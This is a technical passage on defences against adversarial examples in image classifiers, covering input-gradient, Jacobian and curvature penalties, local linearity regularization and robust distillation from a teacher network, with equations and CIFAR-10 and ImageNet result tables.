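$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The linear term $g^\top\delta$ is the rise in the loss if the slope stays the same. Each pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$, so pixel $i$ can add at most $\epsilon|g_i|$. The attacker reaches that maximum at every pixel by moving it a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the FGSM step. Therefore

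$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is also the first term of FOSC, the convergence measure from the discussion of TRADES.

The choice of norm matters because an attacker with a per-pixel budget gains more from a gradient spread over many pixels than from a concentrated one of the same Euclidean length. A penalty on Euclidean length is the same for both. On a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient of Euclidean length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 if it sits on a single pixel value and about 55 if it spreads evenly over all 3,072, so the attacker gains about 55 times more from the spread-out gradient.

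The quadratic term measures curvature, which is how much the slope changes as the pixels move. The linear term grows in proportion to the budget $\epsilon$, and the quadratic term grows with its square. Gradient and Jacobian penalties control the linear term, and curvature penalties control the quadratic one.

The smooth and bumpy one-pixel networks from the discussion of logit pairing show why the slope alone can be misleading. Both misclassify the image for every change above 4, but the bumpy network has a dip and a hump before the boundary.

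| | Smooth network | Bumpy network |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss at the clean image | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Rise predicted at δ = 8 from the slope | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Actual rise at δ = 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gap between prediction and actual rise | 1.52 | 1.81 |

A gradient penalty would favour the bumpy network, even though it is just as easy to fool as the smooth one. The gap in the last row is larger for the bumpy network, so a penalty on nonlinearity would favour the smooth one if the penalty is computed far enough from the clean image to detect the gap.

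### Double backpropagation and input-gradient penalties

The oldest of these penalties predates adversarial examples. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trace it to the double backpropagation of Drucker and LeCun, who in 1991 added the squared input gradient to the training loss in order to improve accuracy on unseen data. A training step goes as follows:

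1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get $g$.
3. Add a multiple of the squared length of $g$ to the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the whole calculation, including step 2, to get the gradient for the weights.

The name comes from step 4, because the penalty is itself the output of a backward pass.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed input-gradient regularization as a defence. Zhang and colleagues implemented it for the CIFAR-10 comparison in the TRADES paper, where it reached 95.34% natural accuracy but 0% under PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031. This failure may be due more to the setting used than to the method. An ordinary network of the type used for TRADES scored 95.29% on clean images, whereas robust networks at this budget usually lose several points of clean accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to change the network much.

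Under a stronger penalty, a network can shrink its input gradients by scaling up its logits, without becoming more robust, because the gradient approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this kind of reason. They add that earlier gradient penalties had either not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or not been tested extensively.

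Finlay and Oberman were more optimistic in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019). They reported that gradient regularization works on ImageNet, is competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the time, and does not mask gradients. Later researchers did not accept that it was competitive, and the question stayed open until 2024.

### Jacobian penalties with random projections

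The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Scaling up the logits also scales up $J$, so a penalty on $J$ removes the incentive to do so. The usual penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F^2$, the sum of the squares of the entries of $J$.

The difficulty is the cost. Backpropagation gives the gradient of one number at a time, so the exact norm needs a backward pass for every class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of logits and backpropagating the single number $v\cdot z$. With $C$ classes,

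$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big\|v^\top J\big\|_2^2.$$

In the smooth one-pixel network, the two logits change by −1/4 and 1/4 per level, so the squared norm of the Jacobian is $1/16+1/16=0.125$. Projecting the Jacobian onto a direction $v=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and squaring the result gives $(1-\sin2\theta)/16$, which averages 1/16 over all angles. Multiplying this average by the number of classes, two, recovers 0.125. An estimate from a single random direction can fall anywhere from 0 to 0.25, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. On MNIST with batches of 100, one projection per image gave practically the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

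*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used a random projection to improve ordinary accuracy, and found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities.

Hoffman and colleagues used a Jacobian penalty to cut the average Jacobian norm of a small MNIST network from 32.9 to 1.1, with no loss of clean accuracy (98.9% before and 99.0% after). The network also withstood PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack better than a weak adversarial training baseline. That baseline was trained on single-step examples with a budget drawn between 0 and 0.01 (at most 2.55/255), while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty would do against adversarial training at the test budget.

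Like adversarial logit pairing, the Jacobian penalty rewards a network for shrinking all its logits, and only the cross-entropy limits this.

### CURE: penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group first studied how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, and computed the eigenvalues of $H$, which are large where curvature is strong, before and after. Fine-tuning reduced them sharply. It also narrowed the gap between weak and strong attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, while the fine-tuned network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap narrows because, on a nearly linear surface, one step achieves most of the loss increase that twenty steps achieve.

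They then derived how curvature affects the distance to the decision boundary. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction flips, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In a two-class problem, if the quadratic approximation holds, the shortest perturbation that fools the network has a Euclidean length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

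Suppose $c=0.4$ and the gradient at the clean image is 0.05 per pixel level. With almost no curvature, the bound is 8 levels. It drops to 5.2 with $\nu=0.01$ and to 3.1 with $\nu=0.05$. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the alignment between the gradient and this direction averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 expected for random directions.

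Curvature regularization (CURE) turns this into a penalty. The natural choice is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions $z$. Computing $H$ in full would be too expensive, so they estimate $Hz$ from the change in the gradient over a short step $h$:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

Only a few eigenvalues are large, so random directions would mostly miss them. CURE uses one direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to Euclidean length 1, and adds

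$$\gamma\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

to the clean cross-entropy. The finite step has another advantage. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is piecewise linear. The second derivatives of its logits are therefore zero almost everywhere, while a finite step can still register the kinks between the pieces.

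The step size $h$ decides how much of the perturbation budget the penalty covers, but the CURE paper is unclear about its scale. It sets $h=1.5$ and gives pixel values from 0 to 255, which means a step of that Euclidean length moves each pixel by only 0.03 levels. If pixels run from 0 to 1 instead, the step moves each by about 6.9 levels out of 255, close to the usual budget of 8. The larger step is more plausible, but anyone reimplementing CURE should check.

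The group fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with CURE for 20 epochs and tested them at 8/255.

| Network and training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WRN-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide network, standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The result is 4.4 to 7.4 points behind adversarial training, although the abstract calls the two on par. It still shows that lowering curvature produces real robustness, because the ordinary versions of both networks scored 0%. On the wide network, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-estimating attack SPSA was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%.

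Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later used a stronger multi-targeted attack with 200 steps and 20 random starts. Under this attack, the published CURE network had 37.57% accuracy, compared with 44.54% for the published network of Mądry's group, so CURE's deficit of about seven points persisted. The CURE network's natural accuracy was 80.76%, so it was probably not the wide one in the table.

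### Local linearity regularization

Qin and colleagues penalise every departure from a straight line within the budget, whether or not a quadratic describes it. They define the local linearity measure

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\Big|.$$

For any perturbation within the budget, the triangle inequality then gives

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\big|\le\big|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

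If both terms on the right are small for all allowed perturbations, an attacker can barely change the loss. This bound involves no approximation, unlike the Taylor argument, but it is only as reliable as the search for the maximum.

Their method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), works like this:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take a few gradient steps to increase the gap between the loss and its linear prediction, projecting back into the budget each time. Call the result $\delta^*$.
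3. Minimise the clean cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the gap at $\delta^*$ plus $\mu\,|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)|$.

This search looks for the bumps that mislead PGD. On the bumpy one-pixel network, PGD started between the dip at $\delta=1$ and the hump at $\delta=3$ gets stuck at the dip. LLR's search from the same start moves the other way and ends on the hump. The loss there is lower than on the clean image, although the straight line predicts a higher one, and the gap of 0.093 between the actual and predicted loss becomes a penalty. The search still misses the much larger gap beyond the boundary, but the penalty pushes training to flatten the hump.

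Qin and colleagues got the idea from varying the number of PGD steps in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 0%. With four or more, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. LLR avoided this collapse with only two steps, reaching 44.5% accuracy, but reached only 1.6% with one step.

Under some approximations, a small $\gamma$ also makes the gradient term small. The derivation uses a curvature matrix that for cross-entropy equals the Fisher information matrix, which also approximately determines the TRADES pairing term for small perturbations. Even so, dropping the gradient term lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under an untargeted attack from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

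The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a WRN-40-8 with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, for every method.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

When the attack gets stronger, LLR loses about two points and standard adversarial training loses more than five, which fits the claim that weak attacks miss fewer adversarial examples on LLR networks. LLR's lead over TRADES is less certain. The retrained TRADES network has about the same natural accuracy as Zhang's network with $\beta=1$, so it may have been trained with a small $\beta$. The released TRADES network with $\beta=6$ had 84.91% natural accuracy and 52.58% accuracy under the same multi-targeted attack, only 0.2 points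 below LLR. The paper fairly describes its CIFAR-10 result as matching the state of the art.

On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 72.70% natural accuracy and 47.00% accuracy under an untargeted attack, compared with 69.20% and 39.70% for standard adversarial training. The seven-point gap in accuracy under attack is well beyond the sampling error on the 1,000 test images. But Qin and colleagues skipped the multi-targeted attack here because looping over 1,000 classes took too long, and on CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack had overstated robustness for every method. At 16/255, accuracy under attack was 6.1% for LLR and 6.3% for standard adversarial training, and LLR's natural accuracy was 13 points lower. The group suspects that this budget is too large, since their perturbed images contained visible traces of other objects.

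### When a gradient penalty is enough

If the loss is close to linear over the whole budget, $\gamma$ is near zero and the gradient term is all that remains. A gradient penalty should then do nearly as well as adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found a setting on ImageNet where this almost happens. Their loss is

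$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_1,$$

with $\epsilon=4/255$. The factor $\sigma=0.225$ converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. With both weights at 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. It uses the $\ell_1$ norm, which matches the attacker's budget.

The model is a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, fine-tuned from ordinary pretrained weights for 100 epochs on clean images only. The table compares it with a Swin-B adversarially trained with 3-step PGD at 4/255, both evaluated under AutoAttack.

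| Training | Natural accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The adversarially trained network's lead grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. This is roughly what one would expect if the gap comes from curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the budget. An adversarially trained network tuned for 1/255 or 2/255 might have a larger lead at those budgets. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered natural accuracy by about 1.5 points.

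Smooth activations were essential. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 using the same recipe with ReLU and with two smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU.

| Activation | Gradient-norm penalty: natural / AutoAttack | Adversarial training: natural / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 / 6.82% | 59.46 / 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34 / 30.00% | 59.34 / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84 / 30.58% | 60.58 / 33.40% |

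Switching from ReLU to GeLU adds about 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and one point with adversarial training. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant everywhere else. Double backpropagation differentiates that slope and gets zero on both sides of the jump, so the weight update doesn't account for the effect of a unit switching on or off. Training with the penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first updates. These details may explain some of the earlier failures, including the 0% in the TRADES paper, although nobody seems to have rerun that experiment with a smooth network.

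The same study tried a penalty that constrains only the direction of the gradient. The penalty was lower when the gradient of a likely class's logit lined up with the edges in the image, as it does in robust networks. Training with it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, with 76.80% natural accuracy. This is surprising because the penalty doesn't involve perturbations or their size.

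All these tests used a budget of 4/255, the ImageNet standard, or less. CIFAR-10 tests usually allow 8/255, which makes the quadratic term four times as large for the same curvature, so the result may not transfer.

### Curvature in activations, certificates and fast training

Other work since 2019 uses curvature without CURE's penalty, for example by building low curvature into the network. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, and that the effect extends to non-smooth activations.

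*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on curvature over the entire input space, computed from bounds on the separate layers. A related version rewards a large certified radius, the distance within which the prediction provably cannot change, but only for correctly classified images. The bound's main advantage over an estimate at one point is that it holds even when curvature varies sharply between nearby inputs. Because it covers the worst case over all inputs, however, it is often much larger than the curvature near real images.

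Research on these ideas is most active in fast adversarial training, where the characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, coincides with a sudden drop in the local linearity of the loss. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) therefore penalises the same gap between loss and linear prediction as LLR and rescales the attack step. *SORA* (2026) uses curvature to set the attack step size, with no curvature penalty. Single-step training already computes one input gradient to build the attack, and the backward pass for the weight update can supply another at the perturbed image with almost no extra computation. The two gradients agree if the loss is linear. If the slope along the attack direction instead falls by a quarter over a base step, a quadratic model puts the peak of the loss at four times that step. SORA averages this estimate over recent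 batches and uses it to cap the next step.

In one CIFAR-10 run, the paper's similarity measure between the two gradients began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The paper reports robustness that matches or exceeds that of earlier fast methods, with higher natural accuracy and the same settings across datasets. This approach may well stay in use longer than the explicit penalties, because it gets its curvature signal from gradients that training already computes.

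### What each penalty costs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count a forward or a backward run through the network as one pass. Ordinary training takes 2 passes per batch, the gradient-norm penalty 5, and adversarial training with 3-step PGD 8. The measured times on Swin-B were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds, close to these ratios. PGD-10, the usual choice on CIFAR-10, would take 22 passes, and single-step adversarial training only 4. The gradient penalty takes less compute than multi-step adversarial training but slightly more than single-step. Its main advantage over single-step training is that it doesn't need a random start to avoid collapse.

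Hoffman and colleagues found that training with the Jacobian penalty, estimated from one random projection, took 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training on MNIST and about twice as much for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Computing the penalty exactly on CIFAR-10 would take ten backward passes before each weight update.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count 2 backward passes for CURE and about 10 for a strong attack. Their count appears to include only the two gradients inside the penalty, and differentiating those gradients for the weight update takes additional computation. CURE saves more computation by needing only 20 epochs of fine-tuning, starting from a normally trained network.

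LLR's training time depends on the number of steps in its search. The CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison used 10 or 15 steps, so they saved little or no time. On ImageNet, LLR used two steps instead of the baseline's 30, and training on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours instead of 36. That fivefold saving depends on the 30-step baseline. If training time scales with the number of passes, 3-step PGD would have taken under five hours on the same hardware, less than LLR. By 2024, a 3-step recipe was producing the most robust ImageNet networks.

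## Robust distillation: soft labels from a robust teacher

In TRADES, the target for the perturbed prediction is the network's own clean prediction, which is poor early in training and changes with every update. Robust distillation instead trains a student network on targets from a teacher network that is already robust and stays fixed. The method is mainly for small networks, because adversarial training works much better on large ones.

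### Temperature, soft labels and a defence that failed

Ordinary knowledge distillation trains a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one, the teacher. These probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than the correct class alone. For example, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) also shows that the image looks more like class 2 than class 3. Both networks usually divide their logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities. With the clean logits of the worked example, a temperature of 2 gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and a temperature of 30 gives (0.345, 0.331, 0.324). A high temperature shrinks the gradient by roughly $\tau^2$, so distillation losses include a factor of $\tau^2$ to compensate.

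In 2016, Papernot and colleagues turned this into a defence called defensive distillation. They trained a network on ordinary labels, then distilled it at a high temperature into a second network of the same architecture, without any adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner soon broke it. The defence had masked its gradients, because a network trained at a high temperature and run at a temperature of 1 has very large logits, which saturate the softmax. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 distilled from an ordinary ResNet-18 had 94.92% natural accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD-20.

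Robust distillation differs from standard distillation in that the teacher is itself robust and the student trains on adversarial examples. Goldblum and colleagues tested these changes separately and together on MobileNetV2, which has about 5% of the parameters of WRN-34-10.

| Teacher | Student trains on | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Clean images | 93.53% | 0% |
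| Robust ResNet-18 | Clean images | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Robust WRN-34-10 (TRADES) | Clean images | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Adversarial images | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Adversarial images | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Robust WRN-34-10 (TRADES) | Adversarial images | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| None (standard adversarial training) | Adversarial images | 80.50% | 46.90% |

A student can gain considerable robustness from clean images alone, but how much depends heavily on the teacher. The WRN-34-10 is 12 points more robust than the ResNet-18 under PGD-20, yet its student is 16 points less robust. Training the student on adversarial images removes most of that difference. A robust teacher then adds about 3.5 points over standard adversarial training, while an ordinary teacher is worse than no teacher. These figures come from PGD-20, so they are probably a few points too high.

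### Four losses side by side

$S$ denotes the student's probabilities, $T$ the teacher's, and $x'$ the perturbed image. A superscript $\tau$ marks a temperature, and the first argument of each KL term is its target.

| Method | Loss | What the training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\Vert S(x'))$ |
| Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^\tau(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(T^\tau(x)\Vert S^\tau(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ |
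| Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) | $w\,\mathrm{KL}(T^\tau(x)\Vert S^\tau(x'))+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x)\Vert S^\tau(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ |
| Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x'))$ |
| Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\Vert S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\Vert S(x'))$ |

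ARD perturbs each input to increase the student's loss on the true label, then trains the student's output on the perturbed input to match the teacher's output on the clean input. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha=1$, which removes the label loss from the training objective, and used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10. At such a high temperature, the KL term is roughly proportional to the squared difference between the two networks' logits, after subtracting each network's average logit. With these settings, ARD is nearly adversarial logit pairing with the teacher's clean logits as fixed targets.

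IAD, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2021, weights the teacher's soft labels by $w=T_y(x')^b$, where $T_y(x')$ is the teacher's probability for the true class on the student's adversarial example $x'$ and the user chooses $b$. When that probability is low, the target shifts toward the student's own clean output, as in TRADES.

In AdaAD (2023), Huang and colleagues used the teacher in the attack, which searches for the perturbed image on which teacher and student disagree most. According to *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024), the teacher also supplies the target probabilities for that image. AdaAD takes much more computation than ARD and RSLAD, because they run the teacher only on clean images and AdaAD runs it at every attack step. A WRN-34-10 performs about 70 times as many operations per image as MobileNetV2. Goldblum and colleagues had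 tried the teacher's output on the perturbed image as ARD's target and found that clean and robust accuracy both fell, so this target probably works in AdaAD only because the attack uses the same target.

### RSLAD is TRADES with a teacher

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, viewed TRADES as a form of self-distillation, in which the network's clean output teaches its perturbed output. RSLAD follows from TRADES in three steps:

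1. Replace the hard label $y$ with the teacher's clean probabilities $T(x)$. For training, the label loss then amounts to $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))$, because the teacher's entropy is fixed.
2. Replace the student's own clean output with $T(x)$ in the pairing term, in both the loss and the attack.
3. Divide the whole loss by $1+\beta$, which gives the RSLAD weights with $\alpha=\beta/(1+\beta)$. A $\beta$ of 6 corresponds to $\alpha=6/7$.

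Suppose that, in the worked example, an invented teacher gives the clean image the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The student's clean output is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and its perturbed output is (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))=0.029,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))=0.339.$$

With the TRADES weights of 1 and 6, the RSLAD loss is 2.065, compared with 1.608 for TRADES. On RSLAD's scale, the loss is a seventh of 2.065, or 0.295.

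TRADES and RSLAD differ more in the gradient on the clean logits than in the total. The TRADES update at $\beta=6$ lowers the correct clean logit. In RSLAD, the gradient is proportional to $S(x)-T(x)=(-0.10,\,0.05,\,0.05)$, so the update raises that logit. RSLAD, like learnable boundary guidance, has no term that pulls the clean output toward the perturbed one, so the correct clean logit falls only if the student is more confident in the correct class than the teacher.

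Unlike the TRADES attack, the RSLAD attack has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, unless the student already matches the teacher exactly. However, following that gradient can make the student more confident in the right answer. If the student gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.80, the quickest way to raise the divergence is to increase the student's probability further.

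### What a small student gains

Two groups trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a teacher. Zi and colleagues used the released TRADES network as the teacher, a WRN-34-10 with 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, used a WRN-34-10 teacher with 56.94%. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

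| Training method | Zi and colleagues | Lee, Cho and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 81.93 / 49.23% | 82.46 / 47.09% |
| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19% | 85.04 / 49.49% |
| IAD | 83.24 / 49.10% | 84.33 / 50.09% |
| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49% | 83.59 / 52.13% |
| AdaAD | not tested | 84.74 / 52.79% |

RSLAD beats TRADES by 2.3 points under attack in one study and 5.0 in the other. Much of the difference between these margins comes from the TRADES baseline, which is two points weaker in the second study. In the first study, ARD and IAD match TRADES under attack and have 1.3 to 2 points higher natural accuracy. IAD's inventors used a teacher of the same architecture as the student, so a larger teacher may not suit their method. For MobileNetV2, Zi and colleagues found that RSLAD had higher accuracy than TRADES both under AutoAttack (50.17% versus 47.17%) and on natural images (83.40% versus 80.57%).

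RSLAD's robustness doesn't appear to come from gradient masking. Its ResNet-18 was 4.45 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, the same gap as for the TRADES ResNet-18. Its accuracy under Square Attack was 57.90%, well above its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs, whereas ARD's original settings used 200, so they also ran ARD for 300. The longer ARD run reached 49.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing ARD's attack with RSLAD's raised this to 50.35%, replacing only the loss raised it to 49.94%, and replacing both raised it to 51.49%. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because the attack then tries to maximise the same quantity that the loss penalises.

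Soft labels help only if they come from a robust network. With the same loss, label smoothing gave 47.88%, and soft labels from an ordinary network gave 42.87%. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, mixed the true label into RSLAD's soft labels. Increasing the true label's share raised natural accuracy but lowered robustness, and the best trade-offs were near an equal mix.

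### Matching the teacher's gradients

The four losses match outputs. Lee and colleagues also match how the outputs change with the pixels, using a term they call the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM). With $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the outputs of student and teacher and $\delta$ for the adversarial perturbation, the term is

$$D\big(f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta),\;f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\big),$$

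where $D$ is a measure of difference such as squared error. If a network is nearly linear within the budget, its output changes between $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$ by about $2J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Making the two changes equal therefore matches the two Jacobians along $\delta$, without the double backpropagation that a direct gradient penalty needs.

Suppose the student is the smooth one-pixel network, whose correct logit leads by $2-\delta/2$, and the teacher's correct logit leads by $3-\delta/4$. Between $\delta=-8$ and $\delta=8$, the student's lead falls by 8 and the teacher's by 4. Matching the teacher's drop halves the student's slope. If the student's lead on the clean image stays at 2, its decision boundary moves from $\delta=4$ to $\delta=8$.

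To check the linearity assumption, Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that robust networks departed from linearity by only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. Random noise is a mild test, because an attack searches for the directions in which the network is least linear.

Adding the term improved every method tested. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.13% to 53.10% for RSLAD and from 52.79% to 54.02% for AdaAD, with almost no change in natural accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with a teacher that has 38.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, it raised AdaAD's accuracy from 28.06% to 30.32%.

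### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 from each of six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to WRN-34-10, then fell with the larger WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to teachers too complex for the student to learn from.

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students with RSLAD, using four public CIFAR-10 teachers, and showed that size alone doesn't explain the effect.

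| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student's drop from best to last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |

The least robust teacher produced the best student, while the worst came from the smallest teacher, the WRN-28-10, which is about as robust as the WRN-70-16. Both poor students scored below the 47% to 49% that a ResNet-18 reached when trained with TRADES and no teacher.

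The two bad teachers gave very confident predictions on the student's adversarial examples, and their students overfitted. Lee and Chung tested the link by mixing the true label into the WRN-70-16's soft labels in growing proportions. As the labels became more confident, the student's predictions under attack depended more on which images it had trained on. They also measured the share of the student's adversarial examples that remained effective against the teacher, which was 98.1% and 67.7% for the good teachers and 19.9% and 14.9% for the bad ones. "Effective" must mean something weaker than fooling the teacher, since a teacher fooled by 98.1% of such examples would not be robust. Their method, SAAD, gives less weight to images whose adversarial examples don't transfer to the teacher, and they report that it consistently improves on earlier methods under AutoAttack.

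Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, then looked for the cause. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks in six different ways, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. For the larger WRN-34-10 the number was 1,559, so some images are learnable for a large network but not for a small one. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match it only by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. When they shuffled the labels of these images, robust test accuracy followed the same path as with correct labels, so the network had learned little from them that generalises.

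They proved a version of this for a two-layer network with two classes. A teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable images gives the student a robust test error near zero, while a confident one gives it an error of at least about one half. The proof assumes that the student's weights cannot respond to one of the features, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does. It also shows that a confident teacher is no better than none because the teacher's soft labels are almost one-hot, which makes RSLAD nearly the same as cross-entropy training on clean and adversarial images.

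The group measured each teacher's confidence on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which can't exceed 2.303 with ten classes. They trained ResNet-18 students by five methods, with either a low-entropy teacher (0.059, about the entropy of a prediction that puts 99% on one class) or a high-entropy teacher (1.882). The table shows the students' accuracy under AutoAttack at the last epoch.

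| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

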